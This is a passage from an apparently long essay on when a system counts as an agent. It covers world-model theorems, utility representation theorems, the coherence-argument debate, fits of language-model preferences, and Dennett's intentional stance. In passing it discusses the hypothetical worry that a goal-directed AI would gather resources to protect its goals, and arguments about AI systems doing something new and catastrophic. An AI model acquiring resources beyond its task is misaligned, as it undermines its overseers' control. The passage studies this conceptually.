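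The policies in the theorem take both a goal and a history as input, so a lookup table could serve as one. Suppose that someone worked out the best action for every combination of goal and history and wrote it in the table. The table would meet the condition with a failure rate of zero, and the observer could recover the transition function from it as easily as from a planner, because the proof uses only the actions that the policy selects.

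In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, the observer would need about 50,000 first moves, 25 for each of the 2,000 transitions, to determine every probability to within 0.1. A list of those moves therefore encodes the probabilities. The full table would be far larger, because it also needs entries for carrying out each goal after every possible history. An outside observer could extract the probabilities from the table and use them to plan, but the table has no mechanism for doing this, so they would not help it with a goal that it had no entry for.

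By Dennett's standard, the table has no explicit model, because it has no mechanism that reads one. It also has none by Kirsh's standard, because the table can't recover the probabilities itself, though the observer can recover each one with about five well-chosen questions. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that the system can use it easily.

The theorem implies that a broadly competent system must carry some information about how its world works. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for this information inside capable networks, including those that nobody designed to have a model. A network computes its actions from its activations, so any information in its policy must also be in its activations, though it may be too scattered for a simple probe to find.

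A system can have an excellent model and still fail the test. A robot might know exactly how often the door opens but be bad at working out the odds of seven successes in ten attempts. Its choices would then switch in the wrong places, so the observer would recover the wrong probability. Richens and colleagues note that probing might succeed here, because it doesn't depend on how well the system acts on what it knows.

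## When does a utility function say something about a system?

In the sticking door example, the observer had to know the robot's goal to learn anything about the door from its choices. The third question is whether we can model a system as having a utility function, using its choices to infer what it values. If the function may depend on everything that happens, we can model any system this way, even a stopped clock. The question is informative only under further conditions, and researchers disagree about which ones.

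### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result in the 1940s. Their agent compares lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem places four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
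- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

An agent meets all four conditions exactly when someone can assign a number *u*(*o*) to each outcome *o* so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

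Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*).

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the preferences fix everything else.

Suppose the grid robot most prefers reaching the charger in eight moves and least prefers never reaching it, and we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. If it is indifferent between arriving in ten moves for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of eight moves and a 10% chance of never arriving, then ten moves has a utility of 0.9. The robot must therefore choose a certain ten moves over a gamble with only an 80% chance of eight moves and a 20% chance of never arriving. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but the robot's choices among all of them follow from just ten utilities.

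Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the agent's probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that constructs them from the agent's preferences (Thornley, 2023, *There are no coherence theorems*). If the robot would rather win a prize when the door opens than win the same prize when the door sticks, it treats opening as more likely. With enough such comparisons, and if the agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, one can work out both what it believes and what it values.

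Both theorems start from an agent's preferences, not from observed behaviour. These preferences cover options the agent will never face and compare mutually exclusive outcomes. An observer sees only what the system did, at different times, with the options it had, and usually doesn't know what it believed. A thermostat never chooses between lotteries, so anyone who calls it a utility maximiser must first assign it preferences, and can choose ones that fit its behaviour.

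### A function for every policy

The argument that some utility function fits any policy takes four steps:

1. Take any policy, which gives an action for every possible history.
2. Pick out the complete histories in which every action is the one the policy gives.
3. Assign a utility of 1 to these histories and 0 to all others.
4. The policy then achieves a utility of 1 whatever its environment does, and no policy can achieve more.

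If an observer has seen only one run, it is enough for the utility function to assign 1 to the history that occurred. Shah's version awards a point for each action that matches the policy and adds them up. One commenter pointed out a loophole when a run can end early. If the policy soon drives the robot off a ledge, another policy could make one wrong move to keep the robot on the floor, then go on collecting points. Awarding no points after the first wrong move closes the loophole.

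Issawiki lists an agent that always twitches among its test cases and points to a comment by Jessica Taylor. Shah used the same example. The robot twitches at every step and does nothing else, so few people would say that it has a goal. Taylor gave a utility function for it, in which a twitch at time *t* is worth 1/3ᵗ and everything else is worth nothing. The first twitch is worth 1, and all later twitches together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. At every step, the current twitch is worth twice as much as all the twitches after it combined, so the robot would always lose utility by skipping a twitch to protect its future ones.

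This answered a worry that a robot which valued twitching would gather resources to make sure it could keep twitching. The worry is reasonable for a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, but Taylor's function describes the twitching robot equally well, and a maximiser of that function just twitches. Another participant objected that a real robot's motor cable can break, after which the robot might do whatever restored its ability to twitch. Taylor replied that in the usual formal models an agent can always take any of its actions, and that one could write another function to fit a model where this isn't true.

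A robot that moves at random needs a different function. Suppose it makes ten moves, tossing a coin each time to choose left or right. A function that assigns 1 to the sequence that came up and 0 to every other doesn't fit this policy, because the coin had only one chance in 1,024 of producing that sequence, and a robot maximising the function would have chosen those moves without tossing. A random policy maximises expected utility only if all the moves it might make are tied. The function must therefore assign the same number to every sequence, and such a function fits every other policy too.

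Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends only on the traveller's city and money, the first payment implies that San Jose is worth more than San Francisco, the second that Berkeley is worth more than San Jose, and the third that San Francisco is worth more than Berkeley. No assignment of utilities satisfies all three. A travel agent could keep selling this person the same trip forever, which decision theorists call a money pump. But if utility depends on whole histories, the payments can be consistent, because the traveller may like round trips enough to pay $150 for one.

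Philosophers call this second reading fine individuation. Under it, "San Francisco after a tour of the bay" is a different option from "San Francisco". An observer can always divide the options this way, because the traveller comes back older and with new memories, so no choice repeats exactly. One philosopher's solution was to ask people whether they had distinguished the options this way when they chose. Asking is necessary because the choices alone can't reveal an inconsistency.

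### The dispute over coherence arguments

According to coherence arguments, a sufficiently capable agent will act like an expected utility maximiser, because otherwise it would do badly by its own standards. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets out Yudkowsky's version. In this version, an agent that violates the rules of probability and decision theory behaves wastefully, for example by paying for a round trip it didn't want. Strong and general optimization should remove any waste that is easy to detect, so people should not expect to predict where a highly optimized agent will violate the rules.

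Shah replied that this is true but empty, because a utility function over histories fits every agent. It can't show that capable agents pursue goals, since one also fits the twitching robot. He argued that assuming the agent is intelligent doesn't help either, because a system might contain an excellent predictor of the future that has no influence on its actions. He accepted that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but for reasons to do with people rather than with the theorems. A reviewer of his post agreed about the mathematics but thought he was arguing against a claim Yudkowsky hadn't made. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximisation is the right model of it. Shah didn't dispute this, but said that many readers had taken away the stronger claim that capable agents pursue goals.

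Richard Ngo examined what "coherent" could mean for an agent observed over time. If the agent's preferences concern whole histories, any behaviour is coherent. If they concern only the state of the world at each moment, the circular traveller is incoherent, but so are people with ordinary aims. For example, someone may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next millennium, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Even this narrower definition rules out no behaviour if the agent may be indifferent between all states or hold strange enough beliefs. A traveller who thinks that each ticket wins a lottery is not wasting money, given his beliefs. According to Shimi and colleagues' *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, Ngo concluded that coherence arguments have content only if we limit preferences to what humans consider relevant,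 and that it is more honest to speak of goal-directedness and admit that the notion is subjective.

One reader replied that ruling out indifference is less arbitrary than it looks, because exact ties have probability zero if an agent's values are drawn at random from a continuous range. This doesn't solve the problem of the strange beliefs.

Wei Dai tried to defend the argument by counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process that could plausibly exist would favor one over the other. Suppose a robot twitches in a random pattern. No process that might have shaped the robot would favor this pattern over another, so both belong to the same outcome, and no utility function can single out the pattern that occurred. The construction that fits a utility function to every policy then fails. Ngo answered that the argument now depends on facts about which goals to expect, and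 that coherence adds little once we have those facts.

Dai also listed reasons a highly optimized agent could still be incoherent. It might meet situations unlike any it was optimized for. Removing an inconsistency might take more computing power than it saves. Or its builders might want it to be inconsistent. Under one proposal, a randomly chosen moral theory would govern each decision of an AI system, because the builders don't know how to combine the theories.

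Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, called an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She granted that coherence excludes no behaviour, but argued that it can still make some behaviour more probable. The circular traveller could become coherent by coming to like round trips or by settling on a favourite city. The second seems more likely, and it makes the traveller more goal-directed. Grace's argument therefore depends on some expectation about where agents start and how they change, which the theorems don't provide.

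Shah thought that this argument works if we assume the agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumption already amounts to goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that the pressure towards coherence applies only to entities that have preferences. Ngo objected that a better argument for thinking AI systems will probably maximise expected utility doesn't help until someone explains what maximising expected utility means for a real system, in a way that doesn't apply to every system.

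Thornley objects to the word "theorem". The representation theorems prove that preferences which meet certain conditions fit a utility function, but not that an agent which breaks the conditions will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that it will, but Thornley points out that they rely on substantive assumptions, which may be false.

His main example is completeness. Suppose someone has a job offer in Paris and can swap it for one in Tokyo. She prefers neither job, but she isn't indifferent either, because a slightly lower salary in Paris would not make her prefer Tokyo. If she swaps Paris for Tokyo, and then Tokyo for the worse-paid job in Paris, she ends up worse off than she started. She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Nobody can then exploit her incomplete preferences, even though no single utility function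 represents them.

In the discussion of Thornley's post, one reader accepted that agents can lack complete preferences, but thought that they look more like von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents once they can trade over time. For example, under the rule, the job-seeker will refuse the worse-paid job in Paris after giving up the better one there, so she behaves as though she ranked it below Tokyo. The gap in her preferences closes as she makes choices, but how it closes depends on which offers came first.

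In the comments on Shah's post, Yudkowsky objected that agents are usually trained on results, so training penalises those that go round in circles, and a preference for circular histories would not survive. A critic replied that this is a good argument, but that it depends on the premise about training, and that one also has to show that the agent cares about outcomes. He imagined a school class running a play stock market in which nobody cares about winning and everyone wants the prices to spell out rude numbers. The market would offer many easy profits that no one takes. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of play money, leaving the market to anyone who traded consistently. Both could be right, since the second reply requires at least one trader who cares about money.

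### Three ways to give the question content

Shah's construction depends on an unrestricted utility function, so one remedy is to restrict it. If utility depends only on the state of the world, and the state keeps no log of actions, the function can no longer reward the twitch itself. But a robot that circles endlessly around four squares of the grid still maximises a function that gives those four squares 1 and the others 0. The restriction also excludes the aim of having a book read every year. Shimi and colleagues describe a subtler limit, taken from another post. It admits only classes of utility functions where the system's available actions change how much utility it can expect, which excludes functions that the agent satisfies whatever it does.

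Issawiki lists further conditions to add to "expected utility maximiser", such as that the agent can turn extra resources into extra utility, or that its utility function is typical of the possible ones. Each condition excludes the twitching robot, which has no use for resources and has very unusual values. But each is also an assumption about the system that needs its own evidence.

Another remedy is to require the function to be simple. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and asks instead whether a utility function is the best explanation of what the system does. One can compare two programs that predict the system, one that describes its mechanism and one that computes which action maximises a utility function. For the twitching robot, the first program is a single instruction to twitch.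 The second must contain the same information in its utility function, plus the machinery for maximising it, so Fernandez counts it as longer and no better at predicting. For a strong chess program, by contrast, "it plays to win" is a short description that lets an observer predict the result of most games without knowing the program's code.

Later work has turned this comparison into numerical measures of goal-directedness. Shah had considered a similar definition and doubted its value. He thought that "an agent seeking a particular goal" is one of the simplest models available for any system, and that people attribute a goal to a system when they know little about it, then switch to a more accurate model as they learn more.

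Simplicity has a further limit, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Real agents make mistakes, so to explain their behaviour one needs both a reward function, which states what they want, and a planner, which states how they turn wants into actions. The feedback robot that pushes forever against a blocked square might want to reach the charger and be bad at it. Or it might want to push against the obstacle and be perfect at it. Any policy has at least three explanations of this artificial kind:

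- The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by its own standards, and wants the opposite of what it does.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply contains the policy.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't eliminate these three. Each can be written as the policy itself plus a few fixed lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any planner and reward function that explain the policy are enough to compute it. The three artificial explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. The explanation that people would consider correct, which gives the agent particular wants and weaknesses, may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what an irrational agent wants requires assumptions about its rationality or values that can't be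 inferred from its behaviour, however much one observes.

This doesn't refute Fernandez, who asks whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does. That question has a clear answer for the twitching robot. But for a system that pursues a goal imperfectly, simplicity alone can't determine which goal it has and which actions are mistakes.

The remaining remedy is to use the function to predict choices that the observer did not use to find it. A function that gives 1 to a past history and 0 to the rest cannot do this, because it gives every new history the same value. An observer who has watched the planner on ten floors and thinks it wants to reach the charger quickly can move the charger, block a square and predict its next route. Similarly, if the traveller really likes round trips, he should buy another circular tour but refuse a ticket that leaves him stranded in Berkeley.

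We learn more from predicting a system correctly when it could have done many different things. In an older discussion of robot vacuum cleaners, one participant insisted that a thermostat also has a utility function, and another kept asking him to write it down. A third said that knowing people's motives is useful because it narrows down the many things they could do. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so we already know what it will do from how it is built. The fourth question is about predicting a system from what it believes and wants, which doesn't require precise numbers.

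### Taking the maximum

Rice's stronger variant asks whether one can model a system as having a utility function and selecting the action with the highest score. Mathematicians write this as an argmax, the argument (here, the action) at which a function is greatest:

*a** = argmaxₐ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *u*(*s*′),

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ the next one and *a* an action. For longer plans, the sum runs over whole futures.

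The stronger variant also requires the system to take the top-scoring action every time, which excludes systems that don't always act on their preferences. A smoker may rank quitting above smoking whenever anyone asks, and still light a cigarette. Her stated preferences fit a utility function, but her actions don't maximise it. A system that usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one also fails the requirement. Both still have a utility function in a loose sense.

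The requirement doesn't remove the triviality, since Shah's function makes every action of every policy the highest-scoring one. It has content only when combined with a restriction on the function. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* combines the two in a standard that a system meets if its decisions are well described as approximately choosing the action that scores highest under a single fixed utility function over states. The post argues that humans and other animals do badly by this standard, because assuming that their final goals never change doesn't predict their behavior well. It also expresses doubt that advanced AI systems will meet the standard, but describes its claims as low-confidence speculation.

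A system can meet the standard without searching, because the formula specifies only which action comes out, and many procedures can produce that action. If the utility of a square on the empty floor is minus its distance from the charger, the planner, the feedback robot and the copied table all choose the move with the highest utility at every step. The planner finds that move by comparing routes, the feedback robot by checking which side the charger is on, and the copied table by looking it up in a list.

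In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness, which can be established from behaviour alone, from goal-directedness, which depends on what the system represents internally. He argues that purely behavioural accounts of AI agency require a system to be coherent, because they attribute beliefs and goals to it based on the pattern of its actions. An account based on real internal representations doesn't need this requirement, since a system could store two conflicting goals separately and act on whichever was active.

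This also explains why Shah treats a utility function that is explicitly represented in a system differently from one that merely fits the system's behaviour. If a program contains the function and maximises it, he expects goal-directed behaviour most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. But one has to look inside the program to learn that it contains the function.

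### Fitting utility functions to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of large language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or some event in world affairs, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because models often favour whichever comes first. They used the share of answers that chose each option as the probability that the model preferred it to the other.

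To these probabilities they fitted a model from psychology, in which the value of each outcome varies at random around an average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages μₓ and μᵧ and variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the probability of choosing *x* is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the system should choose *x* 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model has only 1,000 numbers with which to account for them. A good fit is therefore a real finding, unlike a function that has a separate value for every history.

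The fit was better for more capable models. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle fell below 1%. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

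These were all answers to the same kind of question, but Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions and checked whether models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted new choices moderately well, but this result falls well short of Rice's stronger variant. The fitted model allows for random errors, so even a perfect fit would show only that a language model tends to choose the better option.

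The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between human lives. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued a life in some countries several times as highly as a life in others. This inference depends heavily on the form of the question. A model that must choose between saving people in two countries cannot answer that they matter equally, and the method turns a small but consistent lean toward one country into a large ratio of lives. Swapping the order of the options corrects for a preference for whichever comes first, but not for the effects of wording.

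Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the stability of the values that language models express in surveys. They found that the answers changed considerably with the format of the question, and that minor changes of method could reverse an evaluation's apparent result. A utility function that fits one set of answers well can fail when the same questions are worded differently. Letting utility depend on the wording could make it fit both, but this is the same step as explaining the circular traveller's choices by saying that he likes round trips.

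## What does it mean to take the intentional stance towards a system?

The fourth question is whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires helps to predict what it will do. Someone who sees a woman running towards a stop as her bus pulls in can predict that she will wave to the driver, without knowing how much she would pay to catch the bus. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) calls this way of predicting the intentional stance and compares it with the physical stance and the design stance. The paper's main example is a chess computer whose opponent wants to know its next move.

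### One chess computer, three predictions

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the computer's move using its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of her typed move through every circuit to the computer's reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when something has gone wrong, for example when it is unplugged and they can easily predict that it won't reply.

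From the design stance, she ignores the physical details and assumes that each part works as designed. If she has the program, she can work out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. She can divide the machine finely, into transistors and switches, or coarsely, into parts that propose strategies and parts that test their consequences. Her prediction fails if a part breaks down, because the design describes only what the machine does when it works.

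By 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the program had, and expecting the program to make it. This is riskier than the design stance because it relies on the design being good as well as on the machine working. If the program handles endgames badly, for example, someone who looks for the best move will miss a blunder that someone following the program's instructions would predict.

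The intentional stance often can't narrow a chess program's options to a single move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. An opponent who knows nothing about the program can still use the stance to rule out most of its legal moves.

One person can use all three stances on the same computer: the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. In 1971, Dennett treated the choice of stance as purely practical. He thought it made no difference whether we called the computer's information "beliefs" or something else, because the predictions would be the same. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

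### Assigning beliefs and desires

Dennett's procedure has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

As a working rule, one assumes that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone sitting in a room knows where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, one starts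 with basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to satisfy them.

An observer has to assign beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree probably thinks it is raining if he wants to stay dry, but his standing there is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks it is raining. Dennett's rules give the observer a starting point, which is what the system needs and what it could have learned. For animals, Dennett justifies this starting point by appealing to natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that respond suitably to their surroundings.

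His argument against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner shows what this adds. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. A law that connected stimuli directly to bodily movements would predict that the mouse takes four steps and pushes its nose forward without reaching the bar. An observer who attributes to the mouse a desire for food and a belief that pressing the bar will produce it would predict a fifth step.

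An observer can treat the grid planner like the mouse. Its sensors detect the charger and any blocked squares, so the observer credits it with true beliefs about both. Because its purpose is to reach the charger, the observer also credits it with a desire to get there. The observer can then predict that it will go around a new obstacle, without having seen it do so. The same reasoning gives the wrong prediction for the feedback robot, which pushes against the obstacle forever.

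### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

The intentional stance has to provide predictive power that the observer didn't have before. Correct predictions alone are not enough, because everything would pass that test. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. An observer could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, so the prediction is correct. But the observer already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

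This requirement still admits some odd cases. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Dennett finds it more interesting that the strategy works at all in such cases, if only a little, and doesn't try at this point to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we only usefully describe that way.

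Dennett's simplest case is the thermostat, which he would grant about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so its internal states are about temperature only because of what someone has attached to it.

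Suppose an engineer improves the thermostat so that it can see people shivering, hear complaints, use geographical information to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for another job without rebuilding it, until only one interpretation of its states is practical. Dennett thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous but one of degree, and he sees no single point at which the device starts to represent the world.

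An engineer who understands a simple thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us either, so from their point of view we might not count as believers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

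He also imagines a prediction contest. A human listener overhears a woman's half of a phone call and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. This success would look like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction only after many calculations, including one showing that the car will slow down at a junction in time to avoid a collision.

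The Martian could presumably discover the pattern by brute force, simulating one possible set of finger movements after another and noting that the market reacts the same way each time. But he would lack a short description that covers all of those movements.

### Patterns as compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used this idea of a short description to say when a pattern is real. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but the rule for drawing it is much shorter.

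The pattern can survive some noise. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so the list takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even an efficient code needs about 730 bits, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to send every dot. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule no longer shortens the message, so there is no pattern left.

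Giving the picture a name, such as "F", doesn't compress it the way a rule can, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names that are typically about 900 bits long. The utility function that assigns 1 to whatever history occurred is a name in this sense, because it identifies the behaviour without shortening the description.

Dennett then returns to the chess computer, this time in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Mathematicians have proved that these cells can form a general-purpose computer, so they could form one that plays chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand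 ticks. An observer who knows how to read the cells as chess moves could instead work out White's best move and predict that White will play it. That prediction may fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and break the machine.

The intentional stance is useful here because the chess player's behaviour has a compact description that isn't apparent from the rule for single cells. Its usefulness doesn't come from ignorance of the laws or of the cells' positions, since nothing in this world is hidden or random.

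### How this differs from finding a utility function

An observer who fits an unrestricted utility function can pick any function that matches the system's choices. The intentional stance leaves less freedom, because its rules suggest which beliefs and desires to attribute before the observer has seen much behaviour. For example, the twitching robot has no needs that suggest it should want to twitch.

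Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs a certain kind of assumption to infer what an irrational agent wants, and the rules also supply assumptions of this kind. Under these rules, the observer expects a system to want what is good for it and to believe what it has been in a position to learn. This is reasonable for a mouse, which has a long evolutionary history, but less so for a trained network, which has no obvious needs and may not have acquired the purpose its designers intended.

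A utility function can fit a system whether or not another model fits better. But the intentional stance has to be compared with other ways of predicting the system, because an observer who can predict it just as easily from its design doesn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to it. Several researchers have turned this comparison into mathematical measures.

An observer can also take the intentional stance towards a system that makes mistakes. A single circular preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption as needed. If a creature draws a certain kind of inference correctly about food but not about predators, the observer can note the exception and continue using the stance. Each exception makes prediction more laborious, however, and Dennett accepts that an observer who keeps adding them will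 eventually be using the design stance.

An observer who expected Leela's chess network to play the move it rated best would have been wrong about nearly all of the puzzles whose solutions it found and then discarded. The observer could add a dislike of sacrifices to the desires attributed to the network, which would improve the predictions and still be the intentional stance. Describing the mechanism that makes the network cautious would be the design stance. The choice depends on which predicts more for the effort.

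### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every actual and possible situation, even if only one of them were intelligent. His example is a lookup table for conversation, in which programmers have stored a sensible next remark for every exchange possible within, say, an hour. Someone who treats the table as an intelligent person with opinions will predict its replies well, even though the programmers did all the thinking.

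*Intentional Systems* had already conceded that a successful intentional prediction confirms no particular picture of a system's design. Dennett also thought that the stance could not serve as a theory of psychology, because it takes rationality for granted. If we explain a chess move by saying that part of the program "knew" the rook was in danger, we rely on what he calls a loan of intelligence until we explain how that part works. Block's machine therefore threatens Dennett's bolder claim of 1981, that a system which the stance predicts well enough is a true believer, but not the stance as a method of prediction.

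*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If this is right, a test of the right behaviour could still exclude the machine. But Block stipulates that the two systems behave alike in all possible circumstances, so a defender of this reply has to show that a lookup table could not meet this condition.

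Another reply is that such a table would be far too large to build. Dennett points out that a small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, yet brains stay finite and fast. He infers that they must use compact, general principles of representation. So a machine that someone could build, and whose behavior we could predict with the stance across a wide range of situations, would probably not be a table. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, and a machine that no one could build may be enough to support it.

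### Does agency depend on the observer?

Dennett argued in 1981 that anyone is free to take the intentional stance towards a system or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He was trying to discourage a reading he admitted he had invited in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. On that reading, the usefulness of the stance depends on what the observer knows. If a system is an agent when the stance is useful, the same thermostat could then be an agent for its owner and not for its engineer.

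This answers the worry that agency is a matter of opinion, but how much a description helps still depends on what the observer already knows and can calculate. A full answer to the fourth question should therefore mention the observer. In later work on real patterns, Manolo Martínez and a colleague make a similar allowance by basing their criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces some data from other data already at hand.

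A system may also have more than one good interpretation. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict the behaviour of a woman named Ella by attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Both predict well over the years, and each treats the errors as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown is right in this case, but Jones may have been right just as often in others. Dennett holds that her behaviour could contain two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was hers.

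The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed. He thought beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought. On that view, at least one of the two interpretations is wrong, and a good enough examination of Ella's brain could reveal which. Dennett took the language of thought seriously as a hypothesis, but insisted that the pattern in people's behaviour would be real even if no matching pattern were found in their brains.

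### Predicting the unfamiliar case

Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but argues that it can't support arguments about AI risk. In those arguments, an AI system's agency is the reason to expect it to do something new and catastrophic. If "agent" means only that the stance has predicted the system's behaviour well so far, calling the system an agent doesn't supply that reason, because none of the observed situations involved human extinction. Shah thinks that the reason to expect the stance to keep working in a situation that does has to come from elsewhere, such as the system's mechanism, trends in how such systems behave, or the kinds of solution that training favours.

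For example, an observer who thinks the fixed-route robot wants to reach the charger will predict everything it does until someone moves the charger.

In the same discussion, a defender of the stance replied that we can require the beliefs and desires attributed to a system to fit its past behavior and also predict what it does in circumstances unlike those already seen. The fixed-route robot would fail this test as soon as anyone tried it. But the defender agreed that expecting a system to pass before testing it requires further assumptions about how it works. Testers can ordinarily keep adding new situations, but nobody can safely run a trial that risks catastrophe. Shah's point therefore stands, and the case for expecting the pattern to continue has to rest partly on the system's structure.

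### Language models

People often explain a language model's behaviour by saying what the model knows or wants. On Dennett's account, a model believes that Toronto is in Canada if this belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts the model's behaviour. Philosophers call such views interpretationist. An interpretation that predicts well from one prompt to the next is hard to find.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets out the main objection. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that its words don't express stable internal states. The model may be only a "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues' phrase for a system that produces statistically fitting text. In the surveys by Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, someone who took the design stance and knew that models often favour the first option would have predicted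 some answers better than someone who considered only what the model valued.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions. Dennett notes that when people put desires into words, they have to state them more exactly than they have them. For example, a customer who asks for some baked beans gets the reply "How many?" Similarly, a model that has to choose between lives in two countries in a survey may have to state an exact preference that it doesn't have. Dennett also thinks there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs a person holds, for example in self-deception.

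Models can also play roles. Asked to write as a ship's captain in 1850, a model may say that no telegraph cable crosses the Atlantic. Treating the captain as a believer predicts this text well, but the belief disappears if the next prompt asks for a modern engineer. The captain's beliefs therefore belong to the model together with its prompt. A belief should be attributed to the model itself only if it stays the same across roles, such as the date of the first cable, which the model needs to portray both characters accurately. Desires are harder to attribute, because a wish to stay in character would explain both performances, but so would training that rewarded the model for continuing text plausibly.

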